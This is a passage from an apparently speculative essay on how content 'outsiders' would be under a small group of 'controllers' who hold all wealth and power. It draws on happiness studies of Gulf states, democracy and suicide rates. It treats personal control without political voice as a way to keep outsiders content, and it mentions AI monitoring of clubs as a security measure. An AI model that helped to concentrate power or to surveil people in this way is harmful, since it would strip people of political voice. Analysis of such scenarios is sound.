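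Fear could also push the scores up. A Kuwaiti who has seen the government strip critics of citizenship might not want to complain to a stranger doing a survey. But the ladder question doesn't mention the government, and fear would have to distort the answers a lot to explain the whole result. If one person in five added a full point out of caution, the average would rise by only 0.2. Respondents would have to exaggerate by a full point on average to lift a true score of 5.6 to Kuwait's 6.6.

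Researchers comparing many countries have similar trouble finding an effect of democracy. Fischer describes two studies of about 40 nations in which people in freer countries were happier, but the relationship was no longer significant once the researchers allowed for national income. This is only weak encouragement for controllers, who could provide any income they liked, because there are very few cases of wealth without democracy to learn from. Rich countries are mostly democracies, and the exceptions include several small oil states.

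Suicide rates give a different answer. Jungeilges and Kirchgässner, whom Fischer also cites, found that countries with more civil liberty had lower rates after allowing for income. Higher incomes and especially faster growth went with higher rates in nearly every age group. Suicide is rare and depends on many things, including how honestly officials record it, so we can't use it to judge how the average person feels. But a society with a good average on the ladder could still contain a minority who found life unbearable, and controllers who watched only the average would miss them.

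Gulf citizens also have advantages that outsiders would lack. Many have state jobs, and most live alongside foreigners who are much poorer and have fewer rights. If part of their satisfaction comes from being better off than the people around them, that part wouldn't carry over to a world where eight billion people received about the same and a handful had everything else.

### Personal control and political voice

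Personal control means being able to decide how to spend your day, whom to live with and what to do with your own things. Political voice means having a share in decisions that bind everybody. The fourth-floor residents gained some personal control, such as choosing their film night, but no political voice, so they couldn't replace the administrator. Marta and many foreigners in Switzerland are in a similar position.

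Controllers could give outsiders a great deal of personal control, such as over how they arrange their homes, without endangering themselves. Even slight goodwill should therefore be enough for them to grant it, and they would also have a selfish reason to do so if it kept outsiders content. The evidence that people want this kind of control is fairly good, and the evidence that it makes them happier is suggestive. Researchers have not shown whether people who have it, along with comfort and safety, would be much less satisfied without a vote.

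A controller who took the nursing-home experiment seriously would have to be careful about how much a helpful AI did for people. An assistant that planned every meal, settled every quarrel and watered every plant, however well intended, would put outsiders in the same position as the second-floor residents, whose plants the staff watered. Outsiders might be better off with an assistant that sometimes left things for them to do, provided they could decide when.

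Security measures such as expiring money and AI monitoring of clubs would also take away some personal control. The more frightened the controllers were, the less they could leave people alone, even in matters unrelated to politics.
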